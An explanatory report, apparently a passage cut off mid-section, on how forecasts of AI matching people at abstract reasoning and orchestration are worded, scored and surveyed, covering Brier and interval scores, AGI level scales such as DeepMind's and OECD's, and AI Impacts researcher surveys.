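# Forecasts of when AI will match people at abstract reasoning and orchestration, and how they have fared

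## What these forecasts predict and how they are scored

Researchers, forecasting platforms, companies and individual writers publish forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Many predict when AI will match people at some kind of intellectual work. This report covers forecasts about abstract reasoning, such as working out the rule behind an unfamiliar puzzle or proving a theorem, and about orchestration, which means breaking a large goal into parts, delegating them, checking the results and combining them. By December 2026, enough of these forecasts have come due to compare them with events, but it is easy to get the comparison wrong. Some forecasts are too vague to score, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was a good one, and the forecasts that people can already score are not a fair sample of all those made.

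### The two kinds of task

To solve an abstract reasoning task, a person or machine has to find and apply a rule or structure that they haven't been given. ConceptARC, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), consists of 480 small puzzles of this kind. The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, before and after a change, and must change a new grid in the same way. In one puzzle, each grid holds several shapes, and the top and bottom shapes are missing from every "after" grid. The rule is "remove the top object and the bottom object", whatever the size, color or number of the shapes. Proving a theorem is a far harder task of the same kind, in which the solver is given the starting assumptions and has to find the steps that lead to the theorem.

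The main difficulty in an orchestration task is dividing a goal into parts, assigning them to people or AI agents, checking the results and combining them. An agent is an AI model that works toward a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a file-collecting task of this sort. A main agent receives a list of projects, years and document types and must collect the right files, about eleven on average, from a simulated web full of drafts, duplicates and outdated copies with nearly identical names. The main agent may not use any tools itself, so it has to create helper agents, give each a share of the search, and merge their results into one consistent list.

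OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 88% on this task as main agent, while six smaller models working alone scored between 34% and 46%. That gap reflects both the benefit of delegating and the benefit of having a stronger model in charge. Delegation did not always help, as Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 40% alone and 34% as main agent. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison by running each model on office-style tasks both alone and with helpers. One task was to prepare a presentation surveying research papers, for which the ideal plan used nine helpers in three waves. Delegation usually raised the cost. It made most of the open-weight models faster and more successful, but it made the closed models slower and less successful. The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of orchestration. Neither benchmark scores everything involved in delegation between people, which *Intelligent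 AI Delegation* (2026) defines to include the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability.

### What a forecast must state

The prediction "AI will reason as well as people by 2030" is too vague to score. The forecasting platform Metaculus recommends checking whether a clairvoyant who could see the future would be able to say definitely whether the event happened, a test it credits to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* give "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that does not easily pass. "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is the first ambiguous term listed in Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing*.

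A forecast about matching people passes the check only if it states the task, the score that counts as success, the people whose score is the standard, the tools and spending allowed, the date, and who decides. Forecasters call the written rules resolution criteria. Results on ConceptARC show how much hangs on them. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested OpenAI's o3 model, allowing one attempt per puzzle:

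| Solver | Form of the puzzle | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text (grids as numbers) | 77% |
| o3 | Images | 6% |
| o3 | Images, with Python allowed | 29% |
| People recruited online | Images | 73% |

A forecast that "AI will match people on ConceptARC by 2025" is true by the first row and false by the next two. The result also depends on which people are tested, since the 73% human baseline comes from online participants and a panel of puzzle enthusiasts might do better. For orchestration, the budget can decide the result, so Gao and colleagues include limits on steps, agents, time and money in their definition of the task.

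A precisely worded question can still fail to capture what the asker wanted to know. In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Gil (2021) separates ambiguous questions, which nobody can settle cleanly, from misaligned ones, which have a clear answer but are the wrong question. In Gil's example, traders bet on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It launched one in time, but the bet resolved "no" because the contract named the US Department of Defense as the source of confirmation and the department declined to comment.

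AI forecasts run the same risk. The ARC Prize, a contest on an older and harder set of grid puzzles, offered $600,000 in 2024 for a program that beat 85% on its private test. The best entry reached about 54%. Soon afterward, a preview version of o3 scored 88% on a different set of puzzles, but it did not qualify for the contest. Within weeks of each other, the answer to "Will anyone win the grand prize?" would have been no and the answer to "Will AI pass 85%?" would have been yes. A program can also score well by using a rule other than the intended one. On the shape-removal puzzle above, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by the number that encoded their color, which fitted the examples but produced the wrong final grid.

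*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a careful platform like Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions. To lower the risk, Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* requires absolute dates, as well as a fallback source when the asker cares more about the true answer than about one organization's announcement. A version of the reasoning prediction that could be scored might read: "By December 31, 2028, an AI system will solve at least 73% of a new, unpublished set of ConceptARC puzzles, shown as images, with one attempt each, Python allowed and no more than $1 spent per puzzle, as measured by a named testing organization."

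### Three forms of forecast

Some forecasts give a probability by a date, such as a 20% chance that the event above happens by the end of 2028. Others spread probability over many possible dates. People usually quote such a distribution by its median, the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance, but this leaves out how likely the forecaster thinks much earlier or later dates are. Two people can share a median of 2040 while one gives the event a 3% chance of happening before 2027 and the other gives it 25%. If the event happens in 2026, the second forecast was far better. Other forecasts predict a score on a set date, ideally with an interval, such as "72% on this benchmark in December 2026, with an 80% chance that the result lies between 60% and 80%".

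### Scoring a probability

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an AI system a 20% chance of winning some contest this year scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the system wins and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. Anyone who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation for the scoringrules statistics package, explains that some authors add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.

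Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. With a true chance of 20%, an honest forecaster expects 0.16, and one who says 10% or 30% expects 0.17. Statisticians call such a score proper. Simpler scores are often not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a score, where higher is better, equal to the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If the question is whether a die will show a six, a forecaster who says 5% averages 0.80, and one who gives the correct 17% averages only 0.72.

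Metaculus itself uses the logarithm of that probability, which is proper and heavily penalizes misplaced certainty. A wrong forecast loses 4.6 points at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%. The logarithmic score also suits distributions over dates, because it can reward a forecaster for the probability density placed on the date the event occurred.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. About 20% of the events given a 20% chance should happen. Large crowds can be well calibrated. *The knowability of the future* examined about one million resolved contracts from prediction markets, where people trade claims that pay out if an event occurs and the price serves as a probability, and found that events happened about as often as the prices implied. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* adds that some highly consequential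 areas showed systematic bias. The result is also weak evidence about forecasts for dates decades away. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* notes that few public, scored forecasts look more than about a year ahead, and it found a marked tendency to overestimate the chance of a "yes".

A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. If one milestone in five arrives each year, a forecaster who says 20% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't indicate which ones will arrive. The Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones, which Bosse and colleagues call refinement. They had several AI models forecast the answers to 1,499 questions about world events. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than GPT-5, but it was worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones and got a worse Brier score, 0.155 against 0.149.

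All of these measures need many questions, so one correct forecast about AI, however striking, is very weak evidence of skill. If events have a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and one who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. On any single question, though, the first forecaster scores either 0.09 or 0.49. It would take more than 300 independent questions for the expected gap between the two forecasters to reach two standard errors.

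For predicted scores, the counterpart of calibration is interval coverage. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, a study of influenza predictions, explains that a 50% interval should contain the result half the time. A forecaster could get good coverage by mixing absurdly wide intervals with absurdly narrow ones, so a scoring rule must also account for width. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) describes methods for this. A standard one starts with the interval's width and adds a penalty if the result falls outside, and lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance by which it missed. If a benchmark result is 80%, an interval of 60% to 75% scores 15 + 50 = 65 points, while a wider one of 50% to 85% scores only 35.

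### Two simple rivals

A low error may only mean that the questions were easy. Of the questions that Bosse and colleagues' system resolved as "yes" or "no", 29% resolved "yes". A forecaster who knew that rate and gave every question a 29% chance would have scored 0.207, which is better than the 0.25 from giving every question 50%. Questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved "no".

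Forecasts of AI progress can be compared with two simple baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 40% in December 2024 and 55% in December 2025, and a forecaster predicts 72% for December 2026. If the result is 75%, the forecaster missed by 3 points and "no change" missed by 20. But a straight line through the earlier scores gives 70%, a miss of 5, so the forecaster was only 2 points closer than the trend. "No change" is the harder baseline to beat when developers lose interest in a benchmark or when it nears saturation, the point at which scores are too close to the maximum to separate better systems from worse ones. A forecaster who beats only one of the baselines may have done no more than assume that scores would rise, or that they wouldn't.

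### Why early verdicts mislead

A milestone that arrives earlier than forecast can be recorded as soon as it happens, but one forecast for 2040 can't be recorded in 2026 unless it also arrives early. The table below is an invented example in which a forecaster in 2020 gave median dates for six milestones. It also shows when each one will eventually happen, which nobody in 2026 could know.

| Invented milestone | Median forecast | Happens in | Error in years | Chance given to "by end of 2026" |
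|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves new grid puzzles as well as most people | 2024 | 2023 | 1 early | 75% |
| Organizes a conference through a team of agents | 2025 | 2028 | 3 late | 65% |
| Proves a theorem from a published list | 2030 | 2025 | 5 early | 40% |
| Leads ten agents through a month of programming | 2034 | 2026 | 8 early | 30% |
| Runs a small company for a year | 2036 | 2041 | 5 late | 25% |
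| Directs a laboratory's research | 2040 | 2046 | 6 late | 15% |

By the end of 2026, three milestones have happened, all early, by an average of nearly five years. A reviewer who scores only those three will conclude that the forecaster badly underestimated AI, but the errors across the whole table cancel exactly. The reviewer also leaves out the conference, although its median date has passed without the event, which is already evidence of slower progress than forecast.

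The remedy is to score every question at one fixed date. The probabilities in the last column add up to 2.5 expected milestones, close to the three that happened. The average Brier score is 0.24 over all six milestones but 0.30 over the three that have happened, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% each time.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, illustrate the same problem with a time traveler. If a visitor from 2035 asks whether people will find alien life before 2040 and promises to grade the answer, the answer must be "yes", because a "no" would still be unsettled in 2035. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set had settled early in this way, and that the resolution date made at least 10% of the questions in another trivial. They recommend keeping only questions for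 which every possible answer could be checked by the marking date. Metaculus handles the problem in its scoring. A question such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve early only as "yes", so the platform counts the remaining days up to the scheduled close as zeros in the average. Without that rule, forecasters could raise their score by starting near 100% and lowering their forecast later.

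Scoring forecasts at a fixed date still shows whether AI has progressed much faster than forecasters expected. If it has, far more milestones will have been reached by that date than the sum of their forecast probabilities. But the milestones are not independent. One burst of progress can lead to success on a puzzle benchmark, a mathematics contest and a programming test within months, so ten milestones reached early may reflect a single unexpected advance.

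The main kinds of forecast differ in how easily they can be scored fairly. Surveys ask AI researchers for probabilities and dates, and many of the dates are decades away. Tournaments and expert panels use questions with fixed closing dates, so they give the clearest scores, though mostly over short periods. Trend extrapolation extends a curve fitted to past benchmark results, or to the length of task that AI can complete, and gives a figure for any date. Scenario writers, modelers and individual forecasters combine such trends with assumptions about what will speed up or slow progress. All of these forecasts can be compared with AI results on grid puzzles, mathematics and long projects carried out by agents. Each comparison also needs an agreed definition of "human level" and an agreed way to judge how abstract a task is, and several research groups have proposed graded scales for this purpose.

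## Defining levels of ability and abstraction so that forecasts can be tested

A graded scale replaces the question "Is this AI as capable as a person?" with a series of levels, so a forecaster can say which level AI will reach and when. The scale works only if people assign the same system to the same level, and often they don't. Around the end of 2025, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition of it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ajeya Cotra was among those who disagreed, in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The definition doesn't specify how autonomous the systems must be, which work counts, or which humans they must outperform.

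### Comparing AI with a share of people

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to answer the last of those questions with percentiles. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper better known by its subtitle "Levels of AGI", rank systems by how many people they outperform. They rate "narrow" systems, built for one task or a few, separately from "general" ones:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example, 2023 |
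|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

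From level 2 up, systems are compared only with adults who have the relevant skill, such as people fluent in English when the task is writing English. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT "Emerging AGI" overall because they considered it "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging" at mathematics and most other tasks.

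Two judges with good data on human performance should agree about a single task. They could easily disagree about generality, because Morris and colleagues propose no set of tasks and decline to say what share a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high but probably not 100%. Suppose a system beats the median skilled adult on 85 of 100 tasks. A judge who requires 80% will call it Competent AGI, and one who requires 90% will call it Emerging. Judges can more easily agree that a system has not reached a level, since they only have to point to tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

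Later papers differ from the scale's original table on where AI systems belong. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes the Go program AlphaGo as superhuman on the scale, one level above where the original table puts it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the scale treats current systems as competent narrow AI and not as any level of AGI. But the original table lists language models both as competent narrow AI for some tasks and as emerging AGI overall.

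*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports another criticism, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that this scale classes systems only as narrow or general. They propose five levels of breadth instead. Morris and colleagues also rate autonomy separately from ability, on a scale from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent, because people may give a capable system little freedom. Forecasters therefore have to specify whether their predictions about orchestration concern what AI could manage or what people will let it manage. In a follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), DeepMind researchers propose a list of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

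Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score AI systems on ten abilities taken from a leading psychological model of human cognition, each worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

The score covers abstract reasoning much better than orchestration, since planning is worth only one point out of 100 and delegation is not included. GPT-5 earned 7 of the 10 points for reasoning about new problems. It got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other people's beliefs, but only 2 of 4 points for induction (finding the rule behind a set of examples) and none for working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback.

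Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of supplying one fixed test, and they accept that different people could score the same system differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits their definition with specifying the people used for comparison, but notes that the definition does not specify whether a system may rely on a person's prompts.

Judges who agree on every mark can still disagree on the total, because there is more than one way to average the marks. For general knowledge, GPT-4 got full marks in four subjects and zero in culture, which gives an ordinary average of 80%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead uses the geometric mean, the fifth root of the five marks multiplied together, and reports 6.3%. A true zero would make the geometric mean zero, so the calculation must have replaced it with a tiny number, about 0.0001%. GPT-5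 got half marks in culture, so its two averages are much closer, at 90% and 87%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their equal weights are one choice among many. They also warn that a system could score 90% without being able to store any new memories. A forecast that "AI will score 90%" should therefore also set a minimum for each ability.

### Describing kinds of work

OpenAI's 2024 scale has five levels: chatbots, reasoners that solve problems, agents that take actions, innovators that help with invention, and organizations, meaning AI that can do the work of a whole organization. It has no percentiles or scores. Fortune (2024) pointed out that DeepMind's scale has no counterpart to the top level, and asked where superintelligence would fit.

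The scale places reasoning at level two and large-scale orchestration at level five, which also implies that AI will acquire reasoning first, but systems need not follow the scale's order. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than leading scientists can, which helps with invention (level four), but it cannot hold a conversation (level one). A judge who treats each level separately could put it at level four, while one who requires all the lower levels would not even put it at level one. The top level is just as open to interpretation, since a two-person bakery and an airline are both organizations. Interpretations of OpenAI's goal differ even more. Morris and colleagues match the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter to their "Exceptional" level, while Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion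 in profit.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, wrote fuller descriptions. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* (2025) rates AI from 1 to 5 in nine areas, including language, problem solving and creativity. The OECD's problem-solving scale comes closest to a scale of abstraction:

- At level 1, someone has already put the problem into precise terms, such as equations.
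- At level 2, the problem uses the standard concepts of a field such as medicine or engineering.
- At level 3, it comes in everyday language.
- At level 4, the AI has to notice the problem in a complex social setting and develop a way to solve it.
- At level 5, it does so for messy problems that span several fields and affect one another.

The OECD's experts rated AI as a whole at level 2 for problem solving in November 2024, because of specialized planning and logic programs. They found language models harder to rate because these could read problems stated in everyday words, a level 3 ability, but were nearer level 1 in the kinds of problem they could handle. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* (2025) rates language models at level 1.

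The rules for awarding a level are also inconsistent. According to the overview, a system must reliably show "most aspects" of a level, but the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a chapter of the same report, says that AI ranked at a level can reproduce "all aspects" of the ability up to that level. The chapter adds that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, a choice that matters for grid puzzles too. AI was at level 2 or 3 in all nine areas, partly because each scale was designed with what AI could already do at the bottom and what it couldn't at the top. A rating of 3 out of 5 therefore doesn't mean that AI is 60% of the way to human ability. In 2026 the OECD used the ratings to estimate how exposed occupations will be to AI over the next five to ten years, so any disagreement about levels also affects those estimates.

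The OECD has also measured how far experts agree. Its *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes a pilot from July 2022 in which 12 computer scientists rated whether AI could do 13 tasks, most of them practical, from vocational exams. One expert's average confidence was 30% and another's was 73%. At least seven experts, a bare majority, gave the same yes-or-no answer on only nine of the 13 tasks, even though they were all judging the same tasks at the same time. In a follow-up that September, they complained that it was unclear what "human-level" meant, and whether "better" referred to accuracy, speed or something else.

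Numerical thresholds can remove some of this disagreement. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical conditions for each level. A level 1 system must use at least three tools and succeed at least 60% of the time when conditions change slightly. Level 3, "Baby AGI", requires a minimum score for reliable gains from coordination, among other conditions. Judges with the same measurements would reach the same verdict, but they would first have to agree on the tests. The scale also lets each field tighten the thresholds over time, so forecasters would have to say which version they are using.

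### Giving experts a time limit

Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) defines a "t-AGI" as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t and the AI has no time limit. A one-second AGI can answer trivia questions and recognize objects. A one-hour AGI can pass exams and diagnose patients, and a one-day AGI can negotiate business deals and develop new apps. A one-month AGI can supervise large projects, found a startup and make scientific discoveries. A one-year AGI can do almost everything. In 2023 Ngo thought existing systems had reached the one-second level and were close to the one-minute level.

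Because the scale is measured in time, a forecaster can fit a trend to it, as the research group METR does with a related measure. Judges still have to choose the tasks, decide what counts as "most", and decide what the experts know before the clock starts. A commenter on Ngo's post pointed out that a chess grandmaster can find a strong move in one second, but only after years of practice. The commenter suggested comparing AI with a person who starts out knowing only what many web pages contain.

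Ngo also had to clarify one of his own forecasts, which gave a better than even chance that by the end of 2025 AI would "beat any human at writing down effective multi-step real-world plans". After readers objected, he explained that he meant beating any one person across many fields, not beating the best person in each field. For example, if ten planners each excel in a different field, an AI that comes second in every field may have the best average without being the best in any of them.

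### Removing the people

Later in 2026, in another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed three thresholds that depend on what would happen to a sector's output if either the people or the AIs disappeared:

- **Adequacy** is the point at which output no longer falls to zero when the people are removed.
- **Parity** is the point at which removing the AIs costs more output than removing the people.
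- **Supremacy** is the point at which removing the people raises output.

Farming has not reached adequacy. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machines, but by 100% without people, because machines can't run a farm by themselves. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other. Chess has reached supremacy, because a computer alone wins more games for the same money than a computer with a human partner. The table shows the thresholds as output, with the output of people and machines together set at 100. All the figures except those for farming are invented.

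| Case | Machines alone | People alone | Highest threshold reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming today | 0 | Under 10 | None |
| Company A | 5 | 60 | Adequacy |
| Company B | 50 | 30 | Parity |
| Company C | 110 | 20 | Supremacy |

Cotra warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. For AI research, she expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more year. Her answer to "When will AI automate AI research?" could therefore be about two years or about five, depending only on which level counts as automation. Surveys of AI researchers show an even larger gap between forecast dates for automating "all tasks" and "all occupations".

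The thresholds are clear in principle but hard to check, because no company will send all its researchers home to run the test. Cotra expects adequacy to be especially hard to notice, since nobody would hand research over to AIs that could barely do it. She guessed that research left to AIs alone would stop within weeks, but she would not have been very surprised to learn that they had already reached adequacy. The result also depends on how long the test lasts. If research continued for three weeks and then stopped, the AIs would pass a one-week test of adequacy but fail a three-month one. A forecast could use a smaller experiment, such as running one project without people for six months, but success wouldn't prove that AI could run a whole sector.

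### Measuring how abstract a task is

A forecast that AI will handle "more abstract" work needs a way to rank tasks as well as systems. Three possible measures are how long a person needs, how many decisions the instructions leave open, and how far the task is from familiar examples, though each badly misranks some tasks.

Human time is the easiest to measure, but it doesn't show how much abstraction a task requires. Typing out a telephone directory takes far longer than solving a small grid puzzle, but only the puzzle requires finding a rule. A commenter on Ngo's post compared two tasks that might each take a month: summarizing a 10,000-page book, and working out the design principles of a new kind of lidar (a laser distance sensor). The commenter argued that AI can divide the book into parts and follow a familiar format, while designing the lidar requires concepts that nobody has written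 down. Ngo replied that an excellent summary also requires new concepts, and that AI would take much longer to match an expert's month of work than to produce something passable. He agreed, though, that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once.

Counting open decisions seems better suited to work such as organizing a conference, where the manager may have to choose the date, venue, speakers and budget. The OECD's problem-solving scale follows a similar idea, running from precisely stated problems up to problems that the AI must identify for itself. But counting open decisions ranks "Write a short poem about anything" above "Prove Fermat's Last Theorem", because the poet may choose the subject, length, form and tone. The theorem states precisely that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2, yet mathematicians needed more than 350 years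 to prove it. Counting the decisions made while solving the problem would give a total that depends on the route taken and can't be known before there is a solution.

Distance from familiar examples is closest to the usual meaning of abstract reasoning, but it fails as a measure when a familiar rule is applied to new material. Hendrycks and colleagues include a task of putting nonsense words such as "Fleep" and "Zorp" in alphabetical order. Few people have seen that list before, but almost everyone knows the rule, and the task counts toward working memory, not reasoning. Measuring how new the rule is would be better, but a judge would need to know which rule the solver used. It may not be the intended one, as when a model sorted shapes by size on a ConceptARC puzzle. Outsiders also rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell what is familiar to it.

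Until someone finds a better measure, a forecast about abstract reasoning is easier to score if it names a set of tasks, as the ConceptARC question did, instead of a degree of abstraction.

### Turning a vague forecast into a question

Suppose that in December 2026 someone predicts that "AI will orchestrate projects like a manager within three years". Almost every word needs a decision:

| Words | What they leave open | One possible choice |
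|---|---|---|
| "AI" | A model alone, or one with a harness (software that gives it tools, memory and instructions) | Any system that an outside organization can test, with any harness |
| "Orchestrate" | Planning only, or the whole job | Dividing the work, assigning it, checking it and combining the results, with no human supervisor |
| "Projects" | Their type and size | New office projects that take a team of five people about a month |
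| "Like a manager" | Which managers, and how to compare them | Managers with at least five years' experience, compared by the share of projects that meet the client's written requirements on time and within budget |
| "Within three years" | The exact deadline | By December 31, 2029 |

The question might then read: "By December 31, 2029, will a published trial show an AI system succeeding on at least as many of 100 projects as experienced human managers do on 100 similar ones, or on at most 10 fewer?" The organizers would assign projects at random to the AI or to a human manager. Both would have the same budget and lead teams with the same AI tools. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people in such comparisons should have AI tools, and that choice could change the result. Judges who did not know who had managed each project would check it against requirements the client wrote in advance.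 If nobody published a suitable trial, the platform would annul the question, because a missing trial is not evidence that AI failed.

The margin of 10 projects allows for luck. If the AI and the managers each had a true success rate of 60%, an AI that had to do at least as well as the managers in the trial would pass only slightly more than half the time. With the margin, it would pass about 93% of the time, but an AI with a true success rate of only 40% would still pass about 9% of the time. A larger trial would reduce both errors.

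Now suppose that in the trial, the managers succeed on 60 of their 100 projects and the AI succeeds on 40 when leading teams of people. In a separate test, the AI leads teams of AI agents and succeeds on 75. Readers who take "orchestrate projects" to mean dividing up work and combining the results could cite the 75 and say the prediction came true, while those who take "like a manager" to mean leading people could cite the 40 and say it failed. Both readings fit the original sentence. The rewritten question resolves "no", because it specifies a team of people and the AI succeeds on 20 fewer projects than the managers. By the standard of adequacy, though, even 40 projects finished without a human manager would be a success.

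### The case for loose definitions

Some people reasonably prefer to leave terms such as "human-level" loose, because the tasks that people can define precisely tend to be easier for AI. If a computer can check the answer, developers can train a model against that check, and an agent can keep trying until it passes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports this pattern in software engineering. A forecast tied to a precise test may therefore come true long before AI can do the broader work the test was meant to represent.

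Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a cycle in which someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, such as chess, a machine passes it, and people decide that it did not require intelligence after all. Morris and colleagues prefer tasks that people value in real life, even if this means giving up easily automated measures. They expect complex, open-ended tasks to be harder to score but more realistic.

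But loose definitions cause errors too. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that "AGI" acts as a constantly moving goalpost, and forecasters can redefine the term after the event as easily as critics can. Vague tasks may also look easier than they are. In the OECD's pilot, experts gave AI higher ratings on most tasks with short descriptions, such as making a 3D computer model of an unspecified part. The OECD suggests that short descriptions may create "false simplicity", though some of the tasks may have been easier. For example, the experts gave AI an average 35% chance of doing a briefly described manicure and 19% for a fully described chemical hair treatment, but the hair treatment also involves more delicate work and greater safety risks.

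A compromise is to fix the judges and the procedure in advance while leaving room for new tasks. Morris and colleagues suggest a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding. The project trial works similarly, because clients bring new projects and write down their requirements before work begins. But an AI manager could still meet every written requirement even if its team refused to work for it again.

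## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about when AI will match people. Some questions concern specific tasks, such as proving publishable theorems. Others concern everything people do, worded as either "every task" or "all occupations", and the two wordings have produced dates about 70 to 100 years apart. In 2026, AI reached one of the specific milestones, in mathematics, that the researchers had expected around 2050.

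### How the surveys work

For the 2016 round, Grace's team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports 352 replies, a response rate of 21%. The team repeated most of the questions in later rounds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. For that round, the team added four more venues, wrote to about 18,500 working addresses and offered each person $50. They received 2,778 replies, or 15%.

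The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They also had to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and assume that science would continue without major disruption. A smaller group answered a question about full automation of labor, the point at which machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

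Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The team fitted a gamma distribution (a smooth curve with a long tail to the right) to each person's three pairs to get a probability for every year, then averaged the probabilities across respondents for each year. The published date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

The published date can differ from the median respondent's date. Suppose five researchers give HLMI a 95%, 90%, 60%, 5% and 0% chance of arriving by 2050. The average is 50%, so the published date would be 2050, although three of the five think HLMI will probably arrive sooner. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the curve fitting and the averaging require judgment calls. Small corrections matter less than these choices. When the team improved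 its code and data cleaning, the published date from the 2022 round moved only from 2059 to 2060.

### The dates in each round

| Round | Replies | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI barely changed while the date for full automation moved 26 years later, which is odd if both questions measure the same belief. By the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the HLMI date had moved 13 years earlier and the full-automation date 48 years earlier.

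The full-automation date could move further than the HLMI date without a larger change of opinion, because the forecast chance of full automation rises more slowly. In the 2023 answers, the average chance of HLMI rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or about 2 percentage points a year. The chance of full automation rises from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, or about half a point a year. At those rates, adding 5 points to every respondent's forecasts would bring the HLMI date forward by two and a half years and the full-automation date by about ten. Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. The dates for the 32 tasks included in both rounds moved one year earlier on average, though 11 of them moved later.

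Other surveys gave broadly similar dates for HLMI. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and the median answer put an even chance between 2040 and 2050. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey by a different team, in which new respondents gave 2060. The team also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, and their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076. However, the 2019 team had reworded the definition of HLMI, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes, so the wording may explain some of that change.

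### Why the two wordings disagree

In all three rounds, the forecast date for full automation of occupations came more than 60 years after the date for HLMI, which is defined by tasks. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, full automation should come no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the gap exists, but they offer several possible explanations.

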